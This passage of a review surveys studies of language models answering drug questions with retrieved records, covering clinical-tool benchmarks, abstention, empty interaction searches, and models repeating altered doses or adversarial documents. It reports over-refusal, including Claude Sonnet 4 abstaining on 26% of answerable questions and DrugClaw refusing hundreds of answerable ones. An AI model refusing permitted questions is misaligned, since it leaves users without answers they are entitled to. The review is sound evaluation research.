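| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real questions from physicians without knowing which system had written them. They again preferred the general models, and the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

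These comparisons don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the makers of the two tools don't disclose which language models the tools use. A tool could trail Gemini because retrieval makes its answers worse or because its underlying model is weaker. On MedQA, OpenEvidence answered only three fewer questions correctly than Claude.

The benchmarks are also open to dispute. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers objected that general models may have been trained on the benchmark answers, and the team added the 100 real questions in response. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and its disclosures.

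Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried to reproduce two of GPT-5.2's scores. They got 90.0% on MedQA, four points below the published figure. On the full HealthBench set, the model scored 46.5, and the benchmark's own ideal answers scored about 47. The model scored 90.9 on an easier subset limited to criteria on which physicians agreed, so the published 88 almost certainly refers to that subset. Using the subset makes the general models look much closer to perfect than they are, though it doesn't change the order of the five systems.

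A later study found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

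OpenEvidence ran the data collection, and the questions came from its own users, though it also led by 14 points on questions from HealthBench. Answer length may also have affected the ratings, since physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Most importantly, all three general models could search the web, so the study compares one kind of retrieval with another. Neither this study nor the one by Vishwanath and colleagues can establish whether retrieval helps.

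### Do weaker models gain more?

If retrieval supplies missing facts, weaker models should benefit most, as they did in *DrugRAG*. The clearest support comes from *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), a German study that kept each model fixed and changed only its access to the national guideline on mouth cancer. The researchers wrote 50 questions from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the answers against it, scoring accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagging any answer that invented details or contradicted the reference or established knowledge.

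| Model | Gain in accuracy score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 (not significant) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (not significant) | 28% → 4% |

The three weaker models gained two to three times as much accuracy as DeepSeek and GPT-5, though this may be partly because the stronger models were already near the top of the scale. Hallucinations fell sharply in all five models, from 42% of answers to 4% overall, so even GPT-5 had been inventing or misstating guideline details that it could get right when given the text. A general accuracy score can fail to show this benefit.

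Vollmer and colleagues relied on an automated judge because their blinding failed. Three surgeons also scored the answers, but 98.5% of the time they could tell whether a model had used the guideline. The surgeons' scores show the same average gain as the judge's, so both may favor answers that sound like the guideline. The guideline was also the answer key, a weakness of most tests built from drug records.

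Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, found no such benefit for a weak model. MAM-AI is an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 87 guideline documents and passes three passages to Gemma 4 E4B, which has about four billion parameters. On 312 clinical cases from Kenya, the model's answers covered 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. In an earlier set-up, a better search program raised the share of useful passages from 27% to 40%, but coverage stayed at about 13%.

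Retrieval lowered scores more for larger models. On HealthBench, it lowered the 4B model's score by 0.01 points and a 33B model's by 0.10, a large drop given that models of roughly that size scored about 0.26 without it.

The two studies differ in how often the retrieved passages contained the answer. Vollmer and colleagues asked about specific recommendations, and their search placed the right passage among the first five 92% of the time. For the Kenyan cases, the passages MAM-AI retrieved averaged only 2.1 on a relevance scale from 0 to 6. Many covered the right topic but lacked the detail a nurse would need.

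When retrieval supplies the passage that answers the question, models of very different strength score about the same, as they did in *FDARxBench*, and the weakest improves most because it started lowest. Text that is only on topic gives a weak model little help, and it can do more harm to a strong model, which would have answered more questions correctly without it.

One pair of questions to MAM-AI shows how much an answer can depend on a single retrieved passage. Both questions described the same pregnant patient, but one said "severe nausea" and the other "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The first wording retrieved a section on treatment, and the answer named promethazine, prochlorperazine and metoclopramide. The second retrieved a definition, a student exercise and a passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming one, and the answer was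 just as vague.

### Skipping the lookup

A system could avoid the losses if it retrieved only when retrieval would help. Ren estimated the possible benefit with Gemma 3n, another small model, on 300 questions. Making the better choice in hindsight about whether to retrieve for each question would have raised coverage of the key facts from 30% to 35%.

The similarity score between the question and the passages was no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would help or hurt (AUROC 0.50). It was somewhat better at identifying relevant passages (0.72), but a cut-off strict enough to exclude most of the bad passages also discarded three-quarters of the best.

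Ren suggests looking at the model's answer instead, for instance at whether it stays the same when the model answers the same question several times. That might work for ordinary gaps in knowledge, but it looks riskier for new drugs, because a model that guesses from the ending of a drug's name could make the same guess every time.

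## What happens when the database does not contain the answer?

A lookup can find the right drug and still return text that lacks the fact the user asked for. The model should then abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the source doesn't settle the question. Whether it does depends a lot on the answer format the developer allows. Small models that could pick "Not enough information to tell" from a list mostly did so, while larger models writing free answers often gave wrong ones.

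### How often the fact is missing

In *LABEL*, Rayeed and colleagues measured how often different kinds of text contain the same drug facts. They drew three indications and three contraindications for each drug from the PrimeKG knowledge graph. They counted a fact as named if the text contained the disease's exact name or a recognised synonym. The first three rows of the table cover 574 drugs, and the last two cover the 472 that had an FDA label.

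| Text searched | Indications named | Contraindications named | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20% | 10% | 2.43 |
| Abstracts of biomedical papers (PubMed) | 26% | 11% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29% | 16% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 24% | 23% | 1.05 |
| Only the label section for that kind of fact | 19% | 2.6% | 9.85 |

The odds ratio compares each drug's indications with its own contraindications. Famous drugs have long articles and thousands of papers. If most of the indications came from famous drugs and most of the contraindications from obscure ones, indications would look better documented for the wrong reason. For drug *d*, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of named and unnamed indications, *c* and *e* the numbers of named and unnamed contraindications, and *n* the total. Then

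odds ratio = Σ (*a*_d · *e*_d / *n*_d) / Σ (*b*_d · *c*_d / *n*_d)

A famous drug whose article contains all six facts adds zero to both sums, and so does an obscure drug whose article contains none. A drug whose article names two indications and two contraindications adds the same amount to both. Fame alone therefore can't move the ratio away from 1. A drug whose article names two indications but only one contraindication adds four times as much to the numerator as to the denominator.

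The balanced sample had already achieved most of this. The combined percentages for Wikipedia and PubMed give an odds ratio of 2.16, almost the same as 2.19. The text names indications about 1.8 times as often, not 2.2 times, because both figures compare odds rather than shares.

Another possible explanation is that PrimeKG has more than three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article can't list them all. Rayeed and colleagues still found a gap in Wikipedia and PubMed after adjusting for the number of recorded facts. But among drugs with at least 13 facts of the relevant kind, the gap shrank to about two points, too small to distinguish from zero.

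The 2.6% figure matters most to a developer who sends a model only the Contraindications section. Four annotators checked that section for 50 facts that the software had failed to find there. In 45 of the 49 cases with a majority verdict, the fact was absent, so differences in wording don't explain the figure.

Part of the explanation is that PrimeKG uses "contraindication" broadly. Of the sentences annotators read that named a contraindicated disease, about 10% were formal prohibitions and more than 80% were warnings. If only prohibitions count, whole labels contain 2.2% of the contraindications, compared with 19% of the indications. Whole labels therefore contain the two at similar rates only under a looser rule. Under that rule, a sentence that lists high blood pressure as a side effect supports a contraindication in people who already have high blood pressure, although it gives no advice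 about them.

The matching rule is also too strict in some cases. Ciprofloxacin's Boxed Warning contains the words "myasthenia gravis", but the study counted this contraindication as missing because PrimeKG lists the condition as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". Labels lack 77% of the sampled contraindications by this measure, which overstates how often a label would omit a warning that a patient needs.

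### Small models with silent passages

Rayeed and colleagues then tested what models do with such text. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions, each offering five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Where possible, the wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one in MONDO, a disease classification. Three open models from 2024, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question first without a passage and then with one from Wikipedia and PubMed. The table gives the average change in accuracy and the share of questions on which the models abstained without and with the passage.

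| What the passage contained | Accuracy, indications | Accuracy, contraindications | Abstained, indications | Abstained, contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | +11.1 points | +14.2 points | 6% → 6% | 36% → 42% |
| Only its broader family | −8.2 points | +0.3 points | 9% → 26% | 42% → 54% |
| Neither | −11.3 points | −8.9 points | 30% → 56% | 43% → 76% |

Retrieved passages that did not contain the answer lowered accuracy, but they reduced wrong answers more than right ones. On contraindication questions, which ask who must not take a drug, the share of right answers fell by 8.9 points and the share of wrong answers fell by 24 points. Avoiding those wrong answers is worth losing some right ones, some of which were probably lucky guesses, since accuracy without retrieval was low in this group.

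The team also replaced the Wikipedia and PubMed passages with passages from FDA labels. On the 135 contraindication questions whose label named the disease, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the 211 whose label did not, it fell 4.9 points from 17.1%. Across both groups, accuracy rose about 3 points, which could be chance. These changes are relative to answers given with the Wikipedia and PubMed passages, not to closed-book answers.

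Label passages made answers about indications less accurate, by 11 points when the label didn't name the disease. The best arrangement therefore used labels for questions about contraindications and general text for questions about indications. Across all 726 questions whose drug had a label, this arrangement compares with closed-book answers as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
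| Closed book | 43.1% | 30.8% | 26.1% |
| With the better source for each kind of question | 43.8% | 16.8% | 39.5% |

Retrieval hardly changed the number of right answers and nearly halved the number of wrong ones. These models abstained more often with retrieval, whereas sceptics fear that it makes models abstain less.

The result may not carry over to a working product. The software cut each passage around mentions of the right answer, which a real search can't do because the answer isn't known in advance. The models are also far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and a multiple-choice list gives them a ready-made way to abstain.

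### Text that mentions only the disease's family

*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) found that models guessed more when passages named only a broader family of diseases than when passages were silent. The researchers used the same questions and compared each result with the same model's closed-book answer to the same question, to allow for differences in difficulty. Silent passages raised abstention by 28.5 points, and family-only passages raised it by 14.7. The difference was large for two of the three models and close to zero for Qwen2.5 7B.

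An experiment with edited passages gives clearer evidence because the question stayed the same. For 130 questions whose passage named the disease, the team made one version that replaced every mention of the disease with the name of its family and another that deleted the sentences mentioning it. The models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the deletions, and all three showed the effect. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 70% of the questions after the deletions and on 44% with the family name.

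One question was which disease moxifloxacin, an antibiotic, treats. The passage mentioned only pneumonia, and the answer in PrimeKG was pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Klebsiella*. All five models in the wider test picked something else. Two chose Legionnaires' disease and three chose pneumonia caused by gram-negative bacteria.

The answer key is harsh here, because moxifloxacin does treat Legionnaires' disease, as Rayeed and colleagues point out, and *Klebsiella* is itself gram-negative. The models' mistake was choosing an answer when the passage gave them no reason to prefer one kind of pneumonia to another.

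For contraindications, the test also reverses the question most patients would ask. A patient with adult-onset myasthenia gravis who asks about ciprofloxacin needs to know whether a general warning about myasthenia gravis applies to them, which it does. In the test, the model instead receives the general warning and must name the subtype listed in the database, which few patients would need to know. Guessing a subtype from the name of a disease family is a bigger worry for indications, because a drug that works against one kind of pneumonia may fail against another.

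Telling the models to abstain when a passage named only a broad category made them more reluctant to answer in general, but hardly better at recognising which passages were too vague. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on the vague passages, but also by 9.1 points on passages that contained the answer, where accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

### Larger models writing free answers

In *Sufficient Context*, a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found models much less cautious. They call a context (the text supplied with a question) sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer. The questions were about general knowledge, not medicines, and the models answered in their own words. People judged the context sufficient for 63 of 115 deliberately difficult questions and insufficient for the other 52.

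| Model | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% | 83% | 5% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% | 71% | 3% | 25% |

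Every model abstained on at least half of the 52 questions with insufficient context, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered 21 of them wrongly. On three larger sets, totaling 1,452 questions, wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions when the context was insufficient. The problem was worst on questions that require combining several facts.

Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less often with retrieval than without it. Without retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions, GPT-4o on 34% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100%. With retrieval, the figures were 52%, 31% and 19%. They describe this as a paradoxical loss of the ability to abstain, perhaps because any context makes a model more confident.

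That reading is too pessimistic. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the other figures probably do too. A model without a search tool has good reason to abstain on such questions. The retrieved text was sufficient for 77% of them, so abstentions should fall sharply when the model receives it. We can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the fall is desirable and how much is overconfidence.

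Mistral 7B, a smaller model, has complete results with and without retrieval. On Musique, a set of multi-step questions, retrieval raised its right answers from 7% to 29%. It also cut abstentions from 30% to 12% without increasing wrong answers, which fell from 64% to 59%.

### Why the studies disagree

The clearest difference is that the multiple-choice questions about drugs always gave the model an explicit way to abstain, while the main retrieval prompt in *Sufficient Context* asked for a concise answer ending in "The answer is:" and didn't mention abstaining.

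Instructing a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can make it far more likely to do so. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test in which three OpenAI models received 100 questions with no supporting text. By default, none abstained on any question. When the prompt instructed them to abstain if they lacked evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so on all 100 questions and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62.

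Small models can follow such an instruction too. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, required three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to mark each response as "answer" or "abstain". When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered no more than 1% of questions whose passages lacked the answer. But the instruction also reduced the share of questions they answered when the passages did contain the answer, from 92% to 79%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

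Models don't always choose an explicit option to abstain, though. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the right answer from clinical multiple-choice questions and left an "insufficient information" option. GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. This is weaker evidence about database records that lack the answer than it seems, because the researchers removed an answer option rather than the information needed to answer. "None of these" might have been a more accurate option.

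*CLADE* comes closest to testing the effect of the format itself. Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 of their drug questions without listing any diseases, but told the models the exact words to use if the passage didn't settle the answer. When the passage didn't contain the answer, the three models abstained on 45% to 53% of questions and named a disease other than the expected one on most of the rest. Some of those diseases may have been correct, since many drugs treat several. Two of the models had abstained far more often on the multiple-choice version. The models also abstained on 38% to 48% of questions whose passage did contain the answer, so writing freely made them worse at using the text as well as at recognising when it lacked the answer.

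The kind of missing information probably matters as well. A silent drug passage was the opening of an article that mentioned neither the disease nor its family. Many of the insufficient contexts in *Sufficient Context* contained part of the answer, such as the name of an actress but not the role she played. These contexts are closer to family-only passages, which also led models to guess.

Evidence from related tests of newer models is patchy. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) again used only Gemini 1.5 Pro. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models, and found that many still gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

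Models other than Claude are also too cautious. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), GPT-5 with reasoning turned on abstained on 32% of unambiguous questions about family relationships, although the context contained enough to answer them. DrugClaw also seems to have refused hundreds of questions that its databases could answer. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that a model recognises when the records lack an answer. Testing this properly requires both answerable and unanswerable questions, and none of these studies ran such a test on drug records with the leading models of late 2026.

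A separate program could instead decide whether the model should answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer each question, without seeing the reference answer, and it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. They advise against refusing every question that fails this check, because the stronger models got 35% to 62% of such questions right on the larger datasets, often using knowledge from training. That advice suits trivia better than medicines, because a pharmacist can't verify a dose against a record that doesn't contain it, even if the model gave the correct dose.

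### An interaction search that returns nothing

An empty result is the hardest case because it is easy to mistake for an answer. Suppose a patient asks whether Cipro is safe with Zanaflex, a brand of tizanidine. Cipro's label contraindicates the combination. If the software searches an interaction table for "Zanaflex" and the table lists only "tizanidine", it finds no match and passes an empty list to the model. The model may then tell the patient that the two drugs don't interact.

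The same empty list could have several other causes. The request might have failed, or the database might not cover one of the drugs. It might cover both drugs but lack an entry because nobody has studied the pair. Or experts might have studied the pair and found no interaction, which is the only case that should reassure the patient. A table that lists only known interactions gives the same result in all these cases.

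Even official sources often lack information about a drug. openFDA returned no label for 102 of the 574 drugs in *LABEL*, yet PrimeKG records at least three contraindications for each of those 102. At least by PrimeKG's broad definition of a contraindication, a program that treated "no label" as "no contraindications" would have been wrong about all of them.

An empty result can still be weak evidence of safety if the search worked and the database is thorough. Let *p* be the chance that two drugs interact before anyone searches, and *r* the share of real interactions that the search would find. If the database has no false entries, then

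chance of an interaction after an empty result = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

With invented values of 10% for *p* and 80% for *r*, the chance falls from 10% to about 2%. If the software searched under a name that isn't in the database, *r* is zero and the chance stays at 10%. If the model receives only an empty list, its input is the same in both cases.

Small risks also add up over a long medication list. A patient on eight drugs has 28 pairs to check. If each pair still has an independent 2.2% chance of interacting after an empty result, the chance that at least one pair interacts is 1 − 0.978²⁸, or about 46%. "No interactions found" would be a poor basis for telling this patient that the whole list is safe.

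Developers can fix much of this in software before the model is involved. Rayeed and colleagues designed their software never to store a failed request as an empty result. An interaction lookup could do the same, and also send the model the names it matched, whether the database covers both drugs, and the date of the data. For the patient taking Cipro, a message that the database has no match for "Zanaflex" would prompt a second search under "tizanidine", which could find the contraindication. If both names matched but the database had no entry for the combination, the model could report that and add that a missing entry doesn't show the combination is safe.

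## What happens when the record is wrong, out of date or about another drug?

Software can detect an empty search result, but a wrong record looks like a right one. Suppose a database entry gives a drug's daily maximum as 45 mg when the true figure is 30 mg. A model that repeats 45 mg is faithful, meaning its answer contains only what the record supports, but a patient who follows the answer will take too much. Models often repeat such errors, especially plausible ones. How much this matters depends on how often the sources are wrong.

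### Where interaction databases disagree

Nobody has a complete and correct list of drug interactions, so researchers compare databases with one another. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* compared Stockley's, Drugs.com and MediQ. Together they listed 1,684 different interactions, but only 318 (18.9%) appeared in all three. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* found 1,285 different interacting pairs across two databases, with 1,122 in Drugs.com and 724 in Micromedex, so only 561 (44%) were in both.

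Drug databases can list the same interaction but rate its severity differently. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases on the same 107 interactions.

| | Micromedex | Drugs.com | Lexicomp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated major | 65 | 24 | 17 |
| Advice to avoid or substitute | 25 | 14 | 16 |
| Advice only to monitor | 40 | 71 | 74 |
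| No action needed | 1 | 4 | 13 |

If a developer passed only major interactions to the model, the model would receive 65 of these warnings from Micromedex and 17 from Lexicomp.

Much of this disagreement reflects judgement rather than error. *An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software* found poor agreement between Medscape and Lexicomp for patients with kidney disease, and notes that such programs use different sources, rating criteria and levels of acceptable risk. Other differences arise because databases omit some drugs. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found 43 psychiatric drugs missing from Drugs.com and almost as many from Medscape. The missing drugs included tiapride, which doctors use in alcohol withdrawal.

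These comparisons make it less reassuring when a single database lists no interaction, though they cover references that clinicians use, not DrugBank, and so don't show how accurate DrugBank is. If all 1,684 interactions in the multiple sclerosis study were real, Stockley's, with 706, would contain 42% of them. For a pair of drugs with a 10% chance of interacting, finding nothing in Stockley's would then lower the chance only to about 6%, compared with 2% for a database that contains 80% of interactions. The true figure is probably between the two, since some of the 1,684 are likely too weak to matter.

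### How far labels lag behind

Drug labels change as companies and regulators learn more. The FDA approves hundreds of safety-related label changes a year, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* followed 37 cancer drugs and found that 14 (38%) gained at least one new boxed warning after approval. Four drugs, including bevacizumab, ended up with fewer boxed warnings than they started with, so an old copy of a label can also contain a warning that no longer applies.

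Most of the delay in adding a warning to a drug's label comes before anyone has identified the danger. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* examined very serious drug reactions identified between 1997 and 2019. The labels gained 13 warnings, twelve of them boxed, a median of seven years after approval. Ten of the 13 came in the same year as the first published report of the reaction or the year after, so a retrieval system could not have found those dangers in the medical literature much earlier.

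The delay between a regulator's announcement and the new label is shorter. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives dates for three drugs. In January 2006, the FDA issued an advisory about severe liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin, and the label changed in June. The gap was three months for exenatide, a diabetes drug that can inflame the pancreas, and two months for varenicline, a stop-smoking drug linked to suicidal behaviour. During those months, a model that read only labels would have missed a danger the FDA had already announced.

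Even newly downloaded label text from openFDA "may not be the labeling on currently distributed products", so the text given to the model may differ from the patient's leaflet.

A slightly old record may still be newer than what the model learned in training. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy in July 2026. Of the 153 wrong closed-book answers that the researchers could classify, 66% gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, 22% gave another country's rule and only 12% gave a value found in no rule. With live web search, all ten models improved, to between 84% and 95% accuracy, even on questions designed so that the easiest answer to find online was an outdated or foreign rule. The data should therefore be kept current, but the lag in labels is a weak argument for relying on the model's memory.

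### Why adverse-event reports don't show cause

An accurate record can also mislead if it is the wrong kind of evidence. In a disclaimer on its adverse-event reports, openFDA warns that "there is no certainty that the reported event … was actually due to the product." The FDA doesn't require proof of cause, and reports often lack the detail needed to judge it. Whoever files a report can mark a drug as the suspect, but nobody validates that mark.

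According to the disclaimer, the reports also can't be used to estimate how often an event happens. Doctors and patients in the United States report voluntarily, so many events never reach the FDA. Follow-up information arrives as a separate report instead of updating the first one, so a careless count could include the same patient twice.

The number of people taking the drug is missing too. Suppose one drug has 1,000 reports of nausea among 10 million users and another has 100 among 100,000. The first has ten times as many reports but one-tenth the reporting rate, 1 per 10,000 users instead of 1 per 1,000. A model given only the counts could easily rank the two drugs in the wrong order.

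DrugClaw was right that the FDA's collection held about 7,600 reports of nausea for atenolol. If a model turned that number into "nausea is a common side effect of atenolol", checking the number against the database would find nothing wrong. The reports are still useful because they are one kind of evidence behind label changes. A drug assistant could mention them as an unconfirmed signal, clearly separated from the side effects on the label.

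### Altered doses in ClashEval

The best-known test of how models treat wrong text is ClashEval, which Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) introduced in *How faithful are RAG models?* They asked six models more than 1,200 questions on six topics, including drug doses. GPT-4 wrote the dose questions from pages of UpToDate, the clinical reference, and each answer was a number of milligrams. The researchers then multiplied the dose in the text by factors from 0.1 to 10 and asked the questions again.

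When a model's closed-book answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o followed the text 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the closed-book answer was wrong and the text was right, both followed the text about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling correct text from incorrect text, rather than less willing to follow text in general.

Those rates combine all six topics. On the dose questions alone, the correct text made every model more accurate, but many answers were still wrong.

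| Model | Doses right, closed book | Doses right, with the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 86% |
| Claude Opus | 57% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 53% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 75% |
| Llama 3 | 32% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21% | 74% |

GPT-4o got 99% of questions about names and years right when it had the correct text, so questions about doses were unusually hard. This may be because a drug page can give several doses for different patients and conditions.

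The size of the error made a large difference. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4 answered 20 mg without any reference text. When given altered text, it answered as follows.

| Dose in the text | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
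| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4 rejected the tenfold overdose but accepted one that was 50% too high. On all six topics, the further the text was from the model's own answer, the less often the model followed it. This gives some protection against a misplaced decimal point, but much less against a superseded limit or another product's limit, which is usually close to the right one. For example, the general acetaminophen maximum of 4,000 mg is only a third higher than the 3,000 mg on the Extra Strength Tylenol label.

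Models were only slightly less likely to follow the retrieved text when they were more confident in their closed-book answers. For doses, each 10-point rise in the probability GPT-4 gave its own answer went with a 2.6-point fall in its chance of following the text. Models were also often overconfident. GPT-4o gave its closed-book doses an average probability of 82%, but only 58% of them were right.

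GPT-4 also followed altered text more often when the prompt told it to rely strictly on the text, and less often when told to use its judgement. Developers use the strict instruction to stop models from inventing facts, but it also makes models more likely to repeat a database's mistakes.

When given five documents, GPT-4o followed the wrong text 38% of the time, down from 58% in the matching one-document run. But its accuracy on doses with the correct text fell from 86% to 82%, and Claude Opus's fell from 83% to 72%.

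### Newer models

Some newer models are no less likely to follow wrong text. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), Pham Van and Tran altered facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, and gave them to Qwen3.5-35B and Llama 3.1 8B. On questions that each model answered correctly without a record, Qwen kept the right answer only 8% of the time when given a wrong record, and Llama 12%, although the prompt allowed both to use their own knowledge. Having the models first write down their own knowledge of each fact raised these figures to 67% and 32%.

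Pham Van and Tran also repeated ClashEval, with 89% of the documents altered. They calculated scores by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, counting abstentions as zero. Llama scored about −40 with an ordinary prompt and −29 with their full system, which combines the model's notes with a trained program that decides whether to answer. A method that ignored the document and often abstained scored −9.5, but it did far worse than their system when the document was right.

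Telling a model to look for conflicts can help, depending on the kind of error. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 altered passages on general topics. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, and 73.5% when told to override the passage if it contradicted established facts. Accuracy rose from 58% to 79% on swapped names, but only from 69% to 70% on changed dates. The small gain on dates is discouraging for out-of-date drug records, because an old rule won't contradict what the model learned if it learned that rule too.

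Gemini's closed-book score in that test was only 45%, so even the altered passages helped more than they hurt.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on health questions. Helpful documents raised GPT-5's accuracy on neutrally worded questions from 86% to 95%. All three models did worst with documents written to deceive.

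### How far a model should trust the record

These tests contain far more errors than a good drug database would, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own. A model that always follows the text could do badly on ClashEval and well in a pharmacy. Pham Van and Tran show why with a simple formula. Let π be the share of records that are right, *S*₁ the model's average score with right records and *S*₀ its score with wrong ones. For any fixed rule about when to trust the text,

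score = π · *S*₁ + (1 − π) · *S*₀

In the Wikidata test, methods that made Qwen follow the records scored about +68 when the records were right and −65 when they were wrong. Without the records, Qwen scored about −1 in both cases. Following them therefore gave a better score overall if more than about 48% were right. Official labels should be right far more often than that, so trusting them is a sensible default.

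The formula also shows how a fix for wrong records can backfire. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without the text, then chose the answer whose token probability ranked higher among answers produced the same way. This cut the share of cases in which GPT-4o gave up a right answer for a wrong text from 61% to 21%, but raised the share in which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct text from 4% to 17%. Accuracy rose from 62% to 75% on their test, which weights the two cases equally.

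If only 2% of a database's doses were wrong (an invented figure) and GPT-4o got 58% of doses right closed book, then about one question in 100 would pair a right closed-book answer with a wrong record. About 41 would pair a wrong closed-book answer with a right record. At the rates above, the fix would save about half a right answer and lose about five. It would do more harm than good at any database error rate below about 19%.

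A drug assistant could still treat disagreement between the model's closed-book answer and the record as a signal to consult a second source or a pharmacist, though the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Pham Van and Tran measured how far a wrong record shifted Llama's probabilities for the first word of its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.375 when Llama's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

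### Real evidence about the wrong drug

The record can also be correct and current but about a different drug. Suppose a patient asks whether Cipro is safe with tizanidine. Cipro's label contraindicates the combination, but a similarity search returns the label for levofloxacin, a related antibiotic, which does not. The model answers that the label lists no contraindication for tizanidine, and it cites a real label that is accurate for levofloxacin but doesn't apply to Cipro.

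In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) use the title phrase to describe a model presenting one drug's clinical evidence as another's. In their controlled test of 13 models, the rate of this error ranged from 8% to 87% under the hardest conditions. Extra medical training didn't protect against it, and some medically trained models had rates as high as 86.7%.

The hardest conditions were designed to cause the error, so the figures from a deployed system are a better guide to everyday use. There, the error rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. The rate for new drugs is probably higher because they have few documents of their own, so a search returns more text about older, related drugs.

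Models are also poor at noticing when evidence can't belong to the treatment named. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions with the clinical trials that answer them and replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered trials and reported the results without caveats. One suggested that a SIM card in a trial might be a flat, absorbable material. Even when told to be sceptical, no model increased its "uncertain" answers by as much as 13 percentage points on average.

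That result is less serious than it sounds, because the models were asked what the supplied studies showed. A model that accurately summarised an absurd trial had answered the question, though a patient would still expect a warning that the trial made no sense.

### Checking the drug as well as the claim

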